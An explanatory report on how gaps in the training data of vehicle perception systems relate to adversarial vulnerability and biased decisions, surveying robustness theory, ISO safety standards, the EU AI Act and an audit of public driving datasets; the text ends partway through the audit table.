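# How gaps in perception training data lead to adversarial vulnerability and biased decisions

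## What safety coverage of perception training data means

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns signals from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance by laser) into statements about what is where, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, a lane edge to the left or a red light. Driver-assistance systems, driverless cars and delivery robots all contain one, and the software that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph does a related job. Engineers train a model on recorded examples instead of writing the rules by hand, so its behaviour depends on what the recordings contain. Some of the conditions that matter most for safety rarely appear in recordings, such as unlit roads, glare, a wheelchair user crossing in fog, or a road sign that somebody has tampered with.

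Safety coverage is the degree to which a dataset contains the conditions, road users and disturbances that a model must handle to operate safely. A coverage gap is a safety-relevant condition, or combination of conditions, that is missing from the training data or too rare in it for a model to learn. Such gaps are one possible explanation for errors that someone provokes on purpose and for decisions that are less safe for some people or situations than for others.

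### From labelled images to a braking decision

An object detector is trained on labeled images. The label for each image is a set of boxes, each drawn around one object and marked with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes other tasks that need a mask assigning each pixel to a class, or a velocity for each moving object. The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For each image, it outputs boxes and classes. A cost function converts the difference between these and the labels into a single number, the loss, and the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The algorithm repeats this many times across the whole training set. Developers hold back a validation set for tuning and a test set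 for estimating how the finished model performs on images not used in training.

The training algorithm lowers the average loss over n images, (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n, in which every image counts the same. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, contrasts this with safety practice, which typically treats risk as exposure multiplied by severity. The average reflects exposure, because common situations make up more of the data. It does not reflect severity unless developers add weights to the cost function or oversample the dangerous cases. If one image in 1,000 shows a particular condition and the model fails on every such image, it can still be right 99.9% of the time, and correcting the failure would do little to lower the average loss.

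Several steps turn the boxes into a driving decision. Each box has a confidence score, and software typically discards those below a threshold. A tracker links the rest from frame to frame, a fusion step compares them with radar or lidar data, and a planner works out whether the vehicle's path and the object's path will meet. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a person steps out 30 metres ahead. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in about 14 metres. That leaves 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the person, confirm the detection and apply the brakes. If the detector misses the person for that long and no other sensor makes up for it, the planner has nothing to react to. The car then brakes too late or not at all, even though every component after the detector has worked as intended.

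Newer designs blur these stages. Abbaspour and colleagues describe end-to-end systems, which go from sensor signals to a planned path and in some cases never produce an explicit list of objects. Without that list, it is harder to tell from outside that the system has missed a pedestrian. These systems still depend just as much on recorded examples, now for the driving decision as well as for perception.

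### The operational design domain

No dataset contains everything, so a condition counts as missing only if it falls within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light, speed and traffic in which its makers intend it to work. The term comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard on levels of driving automation, and aviation regulators later adapted it for aircraft, as *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) recounts. A system designed for motorways does not need training images of mountain passes. Even a large dataset can be unsuitable, and the University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* gives the example of a dataset of German road signs for a vehicle that will drive in the United Kingdom.

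Standards call the conditions a vehicle actually meets the target operational domain. In practice, this is often broader than the operational design domain (ODD), according to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025). If the ODD excludes fog, for example, a system that meets fog should recognise that it has left the ODD and hand over or stop. If the ODD includes fog but the training data does not, there is a coverage gap.

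An ODD is also necessarily coarse. Abrecht and colleagues note that a description of a street scene can go as far as colour and texture, but that the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so they cannot be specified in detail. The world also changes after engineers have written the description. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which designers had not foreseen. Many detection datasets contain no electric scooters, and a detector trained on them would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Checking such a dataset against the old list of road users would not have revealed the gap, because electric scooters were not on the list.

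### Completeness and representativeness

Safety coverage involves two properties of a dataset, completeness and representativeness, which everyday talk of "representative data" tends to conflate. Completeness, as ISO/PAS 8800 (a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles) uses the term, means that the data covers the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of an incomplete dataset that has no night images although the system is to operate at night. Representativeness means that conditions appear in the data in the same proportions as in operation. If 1% of driving happens in fog, about 1% of the data should show fog. The concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), makes the same distinction. York uses "complete" more broadly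 to include how the samples are distributed, so a set of animal pictures in which the background reveals the species would not be complete.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) illustrates this distinction by contrasting a sample that is a miniature of the population, like a model train set, with one that has something of everything, like Noah's Ark. The ark does not need the population's proportions, and cannot have them, because it holds one pair of each animal however common that animal is.

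A worked example makes the difference concrete. Take a detector of road users and describe its ODD by five factors:

- four light levels (day, dusk, lit night, unlit night);
- five weathers (clear, overcast, rain, fog, snow);
- six road types (motorway, rural road, main street, residential street, junction, car park);
- five kinds of road user (car, truck, cyclist, pedestrian, wheelchair user);
- four levels of occlusion, from fully visible to mostly hidden.

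That is 4 × 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 combinations. A demonstration by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, built the same way, has 32 combinations even with only two levels for each of its five factors. The table below uses invented shares of all frames for some of the levels, and its last two rows assume that the factors are independent.

| Condition | Share of frames | Expected in 100,000 frames |
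|---|---|---|
| Unlit night | 5% | 5,000 |
| Fog | 1% | 1,000 |
| Rural road | 10% | 10,000 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.2% | 200 |
| Mostly hidden | 10% | 10,000 |
| Fog and wheelchair user | 0.002% | 2 |
| All five together | 1 in 100 million | 0.001 |

The data almost certainly contains no example of all five factors together, even though each factor looks well covered on its own. Real factors depend on each other, so some combinations are more common than this arithmetic implies and others are even rarer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, for example, let weather and speed vary with road type, and traffic with the time of day.

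A random sample can miss a rare condition entirely, even when it is large enough that the condition should appear in it on average. A condition that occurs in 1 of 100,000 frames should appear once, on average, in a random sample of 100,000, but the probability that it does not appear at all is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 0.37. Tripling the sample lowers that probability to about 0.05, but the expected number of frames showing the condition is still only three, which is not much to learn from.

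This calculation is optimistic because it treats frames as independent draws, whereas driving data comes as video. If the condition makes up 1 in 100,000 frames but always lasts 30 consecutive frames, it occurs on average once every 3 million frames. A continuous recording of 100,000 frames (under three hours at ten frames a second) then has a probability of about 0.97 of missing it.

A dataset built from these 2,400 combinations can be representative or complete without being both. A random sample of 100,000 frames is representative, within sampling error, but has no half-hidden wheelchair user on an unlit rural road in fog. A staged collection of 24,000 images, ten of each combination, covers every combination on the list. But fog and wheelchair users each appear in a fifth of its images, compared with 1% and 0.2% in the table, so an error rate measured on it would be a poor estimate of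 the error rate on the road. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard make the general point that anyone who samples strictly for coverage should expect the sample's distribution, and the averages computed from it, to differ from the population's.

A dataset can therefore score well on measures of representativeness even when it lacks an entire category. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one of their checks. It adds up P × log(P/Q) over all categories, where P is the share a category should have and Q is the share it has in the data, and it equals zero for a perfect match. An empty category would make the sum infinite, so they set Q to one in a million in that case. As a rule of thumb, they rate any value below 0.05 "excellent".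 If a category that should make up 0.1% of the data is missing altogether, the divergence is about 0.006, well within the "excellent" range.

The measure works as intended, but it compares proportions, which a rare category hardly affects. Stefani and colleagues treat the completeness of parameter combinations as a separate step, taken after the proportions are right, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. The completeness check they refer to works on pairs of parameters, which in the example above means covering 229 pairs of levels instead of 2,400 full combinations. It would flag a dataset without wheelchair users in fog, but not one missing only the five-way combination.

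### Attacks, biased decisions and poisoned data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err, though a person would still read it correctly. In EASA's example, an image projected onto a runway leads a landing aid to warn the pilot of an object that is not there. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern that an attacker places in the scene to make a detector miss or misread an object. A patch stuck near a stop sign may cause a car's detector to miss the sign, even though a human driver can still read it.

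A biased decision is one whose error rate or danger is systematically higher for one group of people or one kind of situation. If a detector picks up wheelchair users half a second later than people on foot, the car brakes half a second later for them. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the training data is statistically representative. Abrecht and colleagues point out that there are usually fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians in the world, and the imbalance carries over into the samples.

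A gap, the subject here, is missing training data. Data poisoning is a different problem, though the two are easy to confuse because both occur in the training data. In poisoning, an attacker alters the data or the model to steer what the model learns. EASA gives the example of someone who feeds an image recogniser large numbers of mislabelled helicopters until it misnames them. A poisoned dataset can still cover every condition on the list. Defenders against poisoning look for harmful entries and remove them, whereas fixing a gap requires identifying the missing data and adding it.

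### The causal chain

This report examines the claim that when a condition is missing from the training data, the model's behaviour in that condition is unconstrained or plainly wrong, because no example pushed the weights towards the right answer. Under this claim, the machine acts on the error when chance or an attacker brings the condition about.

In the cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448, a standard for vehicle hazards that occur when nothing has broken, a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, the component produces a wrong output, and the output may lead to hazardous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues apply this model to a road sign that requires drivers to stop but resembles nothing in the training set. The network fails to recognise the sign, so the car does not stop.

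Networks often give the right answer on images unlike any in their training data. A steady supply of unfamiliar images makes errors more likely, but no particular error is certain. Some errors also don't change what the car does. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also means "stop", the car still stops. A gap in the training data leaves the network's behavior on the missing images unconstrained, so two networks can reach the same score on the same data and still fail in entirely different places. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. Because of it, one cannot predict what a model will do from the gap alone.

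The rarity of a condition gives some protection against accidents, because a condition that occurs once in 100,000 frames causes trouble about that often. It gives a wheelchair user much less protection against bias, because a situation that is rare for the fleet arises whenever that person crosses the road. It gives no protection against an attacker, who can look for a condition the model handles badly and then produce it at will.

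Researchers disagree about whether gaps in training data explain adversarial vulnerability. Some argue that it would remain even if the data covered every natural condition. Abrecht and colleagues lean toward this view in their classification, which lists the brittleness that patches exploit as a characteristic of neural networks, separately from concerns about data. Yet changes in light, weather and sensor noise can trigger the same brittleness, and one of the remedies they list is adversarial training, which changes the training data because developers attack the inputs and supply the correct labels. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a printed pattern that no camera car would ever have driven past counts as another missing condition or as a symptom of a problem that more driving data would not fix.

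## Theory of how much data adversarial robustness needs

Researchers have worked out mathematically, for simplified images, how many examples a model needs before small changes stop fooling it. These results bear on safety coverage because a "gap" can mean too few images of conditions the dataset already contains, missing natural conditions, or missing attacked images, and each has a different remedy.

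### Standard error and robust error

Write an image x as a list of d pixel values, and let y be its correct label and f a classifier. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The standard error is the probability that f mislabels a fresh image:

standard error(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

For the robust error, an attacker sees the image first and may replace it with any x′ from an allowed set B(x):

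robust error(f) = P[ there is an x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y ]

A common choice of B(x) lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. Another limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The unchanged image belongs to B(x), so the robust error is never lower than the standard error. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. In practice, testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack that nobody tried might succeed on some of those images.

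### The Gaussian model

The best-known result on data requirements comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average image is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and each image is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at each pixel. They give θ the length √d, where d is the dimension, so that a typical pixel of θ has size about 1. They let the noise grow with the dimension as σ = c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant. At d = 3,072 and c = ½, the noise at each pixel is 3.7 times as strong as the class pattern, so a classifier can learn little about the label from one pixel but a lot from thousands combined.

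A single labelled image can be enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier's weights are the image multiplied by its label, w = yx. It classifies a new image by multiplying it by w pixel by pixel, adding up the products and taking the sign of the sum. The class pattern adds about 1 per pixel in the same direction, for a total of about d. Multiplying the noise in w by the noise in the new image gives terms of random sign, which mostly cancel and leave about σ²√d = c²d. With c = ½, that is a quarter of the class pattern's contribution, so the classifier is nearly always right.

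An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by shifting each pixel by ε against the sign of the matching entry of w. This lowers the sum by ε times the total absolute value of w's entries. After one training image, those entries are mostly noise of size σ, so the drop is roughly εσd, while the signal is d. The drop exceeds the signal once εσ passes a constant, and σ grows with the dimension. Averaging n training images shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n. To keep εσ/√n below a constant, n must grow as ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d in this model.

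No other learning method does much better. To prove this lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and estimate it from n images. The best estimate has pixel values of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If all of them are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. As far as a learner can tell from those n images, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so the expected robust error is close to one half. The largest of d random values exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(log d), so the proof covers any n up to a constant times ε²√d / log d. The upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of log d and by constants.

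The theorem determines how the data requirement grows with the number of values per image, not its constants, so robustness on images with 3,072 values does not necessarily take √3,072, or about 55, times as much data. The guarantee also assumes that ε is at most ¼, and multiplying 55 by ε² then gives 3.5 or less. If every pixel of θ is +1 or −1, c is ½ and ε is ¼, a direct calculation for the averaging classifier gives a robust error of about 19% after one training image and about 1% after two. A full-HD colour frame has 6.2 million values, with a square root of about 2,500. At that size, one training image still gives excellent ordinary accuracy, but the attacker succeeds almost every time, and the robust error falls below 1% only after about 33 images. Real detectors need far more than one image even for ordinary accuracy, so at most the rate of growth could carry over to them.

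The attack in the lower-bound proof uses one fixed pattern per class. Because the pattern does not depend on the classifier, it fools any model trained on those images. The result also applies without an attacker, if the images have shifted for some other reason and the shift happens to be the worst one within the limit.

A second model in the same paper shows that the amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In this model, pixels are purely black or white, and each matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Classifiers that add up weighted pixels again need many more samples to be robust. But rounding each pixel to black or white before classification undoes any change too small to push it past the midpoint, and then one sample is enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, adding a rounding layer to real networks greatly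 reduced the data they needed to be robust. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference.

A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images fitted its training set even under attack, but on new images it scored about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. Its robustness did not generalise, as the theory predicts when training data is scarce, although other causes could produce the same pattern. Better evidence comes from SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. When Schmidt and colleagues increased the size of its training set, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

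### Extra images without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the Gaussian model, the extra images required for robustness don't need labels. They rescaled the model so that n₀ labelled images give useful ordinary accuracy, while robust accuracy needs about n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀). A classifier trained on the n₀ labelled images predicts labels for the rest, and a second classifier is trained on the images with those predicted labels. Wrong labels cancel part of the signal, but if enough are right, the average still points towards the true class pattern, and its noise shrinks as more images are added.

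Their guarantee for this procedure, called self-training, has the same form as the one for labelled data, but with a constant of 288 instead of 4. It therefore requires 72 times as many images, though both constants give sufficient numbers and far fewer images may be needed. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached similar conclusions in simple statistical models.

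Unlabelled data must still be relevant. If only a fraction α of it contains the relevant classes and the rest is noise, the number of relevant images needed grows by a factor of 1/α, and the total by 1/α². If one image in ten is relevant, the total is 100 times what it would be if all were. Fleet recordings are easy to collect, but most of them do not show the road user whose detection needs to be robust.

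Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 similar but unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and trained a network against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels. The network classified 62.5% of test images correctly under the strongest attack they ran, compared with 55.4% for the earlier adversarial training method they had built on. On SVHN, they removed the labels from 531,000 images and still gained 4 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under attack from using them. Restoring the true labels added at most one point. But the extra images improved robustness only when training included attacks. Self-training on the same CIFAR-10-like images without attacks raised ordinary accuracy to 96.4%, but accuracy under attack was 0%.

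### Features that predict well and break easily

A rival account explains why no number of clean images would be enough on their own. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to the image. Some features may be useful but not robust, such as a faint texture that differs between photographs of cats and dogs but can be reversed by a tiny change. Standard training uses both robust and non-robust features because it rewards only accurate prediction.

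To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled to a person. They took an image, such as a dog, and picked another class at random, such as cat. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classified the image as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10 it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. The network could not have learned what a cat looks like from the visible dog, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about cats.

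The changes in this version may slightly affect robust features, so a little information from visible shapes can leak in. A stricter variant relabels each class consistently, for example every dog as a cat. Visible shapes are then paired with the wrong labels, so a network that learned from them would do worse than chance on ordinary images. The network trained on this variant still reached 43.7% accuracy on those images.

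Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network responded to, then trained a new network on them in the standard way, without attacks. The new network was substantially robust on the original test images. Changing the training data alone can therefore produce robustness, but this method needs an already robust network to create the data.

More data of the same kind need not improve robustness, as an invented example with two features shows. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Feature B averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.04, so it is more reliable. The best classifier for ordinary accuracy weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, so it puts nearly all its weight on B. An attacker who can change the pair of features by a total length of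 0.2 can reverse the sign of B's average but not A's.

| Classifier | Weight on A | Weight on B | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attacks | 4 | 62.5 | 99.9% | 24% |
| A only | 4 | 0 | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| Best under attack | 3.3 | 1.8 | 98.3% | 95.1% |

More clean data lets a standard training algorithm estimate the averages and variances more precisely, so it converges to the fragile classifier in the first row. The fragility is therefore not caused by too little data.

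*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem that also connects the two accounts. The model is a simplified transformer, a network that can learn a new task from labelled examples in its input without changing its weights. It trains on many tasks, each with two Gaussian classes, and then receives only clean examples of a new task. If the earlier training included attacks, the model's robust error approaches the lowest any classifier could reach as the numbers of training tasks and examples grow. After clean training, the error stays a fixed amount above that minimum, even with infinitely many of both.

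The excess disappears only when all the directions that distinguish the classes are equally noisy. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues meets this condition because every pixel has the same noise. The standard and robust classifiers then coincide, at least under the Euclidean limit that Kumano uses, so a shortage of samples is the only obstacle. In the two-feature example, the noise levels differ, and training on any amount of clean data leads to the wrong classifier. Real images are closer to this example because they contain both strong, variable cues and weak, consistent ones.

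Kumano finds, however, that robust prediction still needs more examples than ordinary prediction, even after adversarial training. For the same small excess error on a new task, ordinary prediction needs one example and robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d. Tests on real photographs are consistent with the theorem. On Caltech-256 image classes that the network had not seen in training, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The networks in these tests were small and chose between two classes, and the proofs cover only Gaussian tasks with a shared mean and covariance.

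Non-robust features only partly explain adversarial vulnerability. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalises, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Natural Jammers* (2026) recounts a 2023 criticism that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only in supervised training. It also identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. If that explanation is correct, these features also cause some errors that occur without an attack.

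Adversarial vulnerability may also come from how networks store features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of overlap changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the overlap. In a realistic network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on overlap. They see no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

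### The argument that some vulnerability is unavoidable

Both accounts concern what it takes to learn a robust classifier, assuming that one exists. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, examined whether one has to exist. Their simplest proof places all images on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. If the classifier assigns at most half of that surface to a class, the other labels together cover at least half. Almost every point on such a sphere lies very close to any region that covers at least half of it, so nearly every point of the class is a short step from a different label.

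In symbols, a random image of the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with a probability of at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

V is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of a uniform distribution over the sphere. At d = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, at most about one image in seven million is safe. The formula does not include training data, so no dataset could change the result.

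The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. The classifier must give a label to every point, including meaningless noise, and cannot answer "don't know". The class must also be spread out, because the guarantee vanishes once V is large. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, where the probability is at least 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) and U is the highest density of the class. If the attacker changes each of 3,072 values by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74. The bound then guarantees nothing once U exceeds roughly two billion. A class spread evenly over 99% of each pixel's range already has a density above 20 trillion, and natural images are far more concentrated because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

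Shafahi and colleagues recognised this possibility. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged if ε grows in proportion, so high dimension alone does not cause vulnerability. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to twice their width and height, even though the two kinds of image have about as many values. The paper attributes this partly to the greater variety of the photographs. It concludes that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change to an image.

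Schmidt and colleagues had raised a different objection to an earlier theorem of this type, arguing that its limits would also apply to human vision, even though people recognise the images that fool networks. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that a useful robust classifier can exist only if the images of a class are concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible images. If the classes are also far enough apart, such a classifier does exist. In their counterexample, one class is packed into a small cap on the sphere with unbounded density, and a flat cut robustly separates it from the rest. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists but does not give a general way to find one from data.

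A related inequality limits how much robustness a classifier can gain from better coverage of natural disturbances. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies it to images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation s at each pixel. If a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within 2.3s of an error. The noise has a typical length of 55s at 3,072 dimensions, so an attacker can cause an error in those versions with a change only about a twenty-fourth as long. Cutting the error rate a thousandfold, to 0.001%, raises the limit only to 4.3s, so even large reductions in error under noise permit only small gains in robustness.

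*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds a similar difference in the amount of data needed. Learning to withstand every allowed change to an input can take arbitrarily more samples than ordinary learning, but for some classes of models, learning to withstand all but a small share of those changes takes no more samples than ordinary learning. Random disturbances rarely fall within that small share, but an attacker searches for it.

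In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for the remaining vulnerability. They adjusted random noise images until a network assigned each to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, whereas natural images of one class varied in only 10 to 20. If nearly every direction contains images that the network confidently classifies as cats, any picture of a truck has one of them nearby.

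The same held for CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of images with text. Its images for "a photo of a bedroom" varied in about as many directions as its images for a string of random letters. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have images that varied in fewer directions. This is only a correlation, and part of the high count may come from the method, because random noise already varies in nearly all directions and images that move only slightly from it would too. Still, the CLIP result makes it unlikely that more natural images alone would solve the problem, because natural images occupy only a small part of the space. The weakness may appear even without training data, since *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for networks with random weights.

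### Which sense of "gap" survives

Of the gaps in training data, the lack of attacked inputs has the strongest theoretical support. Kumano's theorem shows that a classifier trained on unlimited clean data can still be fragile. Consistent with this, Carmon and colleagues measured 0% accuracy under attack after adding half a million clean images. Attacked inputs are not needed for every task, since robustness carries over to related tasks in Kumano's model, but they must match the type of attack. Almost all of these results concern small changes spread over the whole image, whereas a patch changes a few pixels by any amount, so a guarantee for one does not extend to the other.

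Having too few samples is still a real but secondary gap. It explains why robustness learned on attacked training images does not generalize to new images, and unlabelled recordings can help fill it. A larger clean dataset is a remedy on its own only when all the informative cues are equally noisy, which is unlikely on a real road.

The theory gives the least support to the idea that missing natural conditions cause adversarial vulnerability. In most of these models, training and test images come from the same distribution, so the training data isn't missing conditions such as fog or groups such as wheelchair users, and attacks succeed anyway. A connection is still plausible, because if a fragile cue depends on one type of camera or one kind of weather, more varied recordings would make it less reliable and training would give it less weight. None of these theorems establishes how often that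 happens, and finding out takes experiments on real images.

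## Audits of driving datasets against safety standards

The theorems do not establish how often missing natural conditions make a perception system unsafe. As a first step, an audit identifies which conditions are missing by comparing a dataset with a list drawn from a standard, a law or the physics of braking. Finding that a dataset has no night images does not establish that a detector trained on it fails at night, because the network may generalise from daytime images. Showing that requires comparing models that differ only in their training data.

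Most published audits examine public datasets, but companies have far larger private ones. Abbaspour and colleagues put Tesla's collection at more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, while nuScenes, one of the most widely used public datasets, contains 1,000 short scenes. A gap in nuScenes affects the research that relies on it, but the data used to train commercial cars may not have the same gap.

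### What the ISO standards require

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no malfunction, so that hazard falls under ISO 21448. This standard applies to systems whose safety depends on using sensors and algorithms to understand their surroundings, including emergency braking and all levels of driving automation. According to Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, ISO 21448 requires training, validation and test sets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

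ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and also covers uses outside ISO 21448, such as an AI that tunes an engine. One clause is devoted to data and covers a dataset's requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with a safety analysis alongside. Verification checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use.

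Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties from the specification: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Developers still have to decide how much of each is enough. ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers therefore build a separate safety argument for each project, and a dataset audit can only be as strict as the requirements they wrote.

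### The EU AI Act and its limited reach over cars

The EU AI Act makes similar expectations legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must consider where and how people will use the system, examine the data for biases that could affect health and safety, and identify gaps that prevent compliance. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against poisoned data and adversarial examples where appropriate.

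Neither article applies yet. The high-risk duties were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and delayed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under section A of the Act's Annex I. The first date applies to face recognition that picks people out of a crowd, but not to software that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity at a passport gate, which is not on the high-risk list.

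Cars are in neither group. The EU's approval rules for motor vehicles appear in section B of Annex I, and Articles 10 and 15 do not apply directly to products in that section. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes further rules under vehicle law. A camera system that manages road traffic could therefore come under Article 10 before cars do, since ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives traffic-management infrastructure as an example of what the December 2027 date covers.

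Even the indirect route depends on which parts of a car count as "safety components". Under EU machinery law, a safety component is one that the product can function without, such as an emergency stop. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) point out that this definition does not fit a driverless car, because nearly every component that matters for safety is also needed for driving. They call for a clear decision on which of a car's AI systems qualify.

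Until such rules exist, vehicle approval mainly examines how the car behaves. Older regulations define a test with a few fixed conditions, whereas newer ones for automated driving set requirements across a range of conditions and let authorities retest cars on sale. Many tests use standard dummies on moving platforms. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise these dummies even if it fails to recognise pedestrians who dress or look different. A car could therefore pass such a test despite gaps in its training data.

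### The Qualcomm audit

Abbaspour and colleagues assessed three well-known driving datasets, along with simulators, studies and a software tool, against the nine ISO/PAS 8800 properties. The datasets are KITTI (recorded around Karlsruhe and published in 2012), nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and the Waymo Open Dataset (from several American regions). All the auditors work for Qualcomm, which supplies chips and driver-assistance technology to carmakers and so has a commercial interest in how the industry judges data, though none of the datasets they rated is Qualcomm's own.

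Their rubric rates the evidence for each property. "Explicit" means the dataset or its paper documents something that matches the property's definition. "Partial" means some support exists, but the publication does not fully specify it, quantify it or make it auditable. "None" means they found no evidence.

| Property | What counts as evidence | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or measured label errors | Partial | Partial | Partial |
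| Completeness | Explicit coverage targets, or checks that metadata is complete | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Data corresponds to the real-world phenomenon | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data, and checks for overlap | Partial | None | None |
| Integrity | Controls against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
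| Representativeness | Analysis of bias relative to the ODD | Partial | Partial | Partial |
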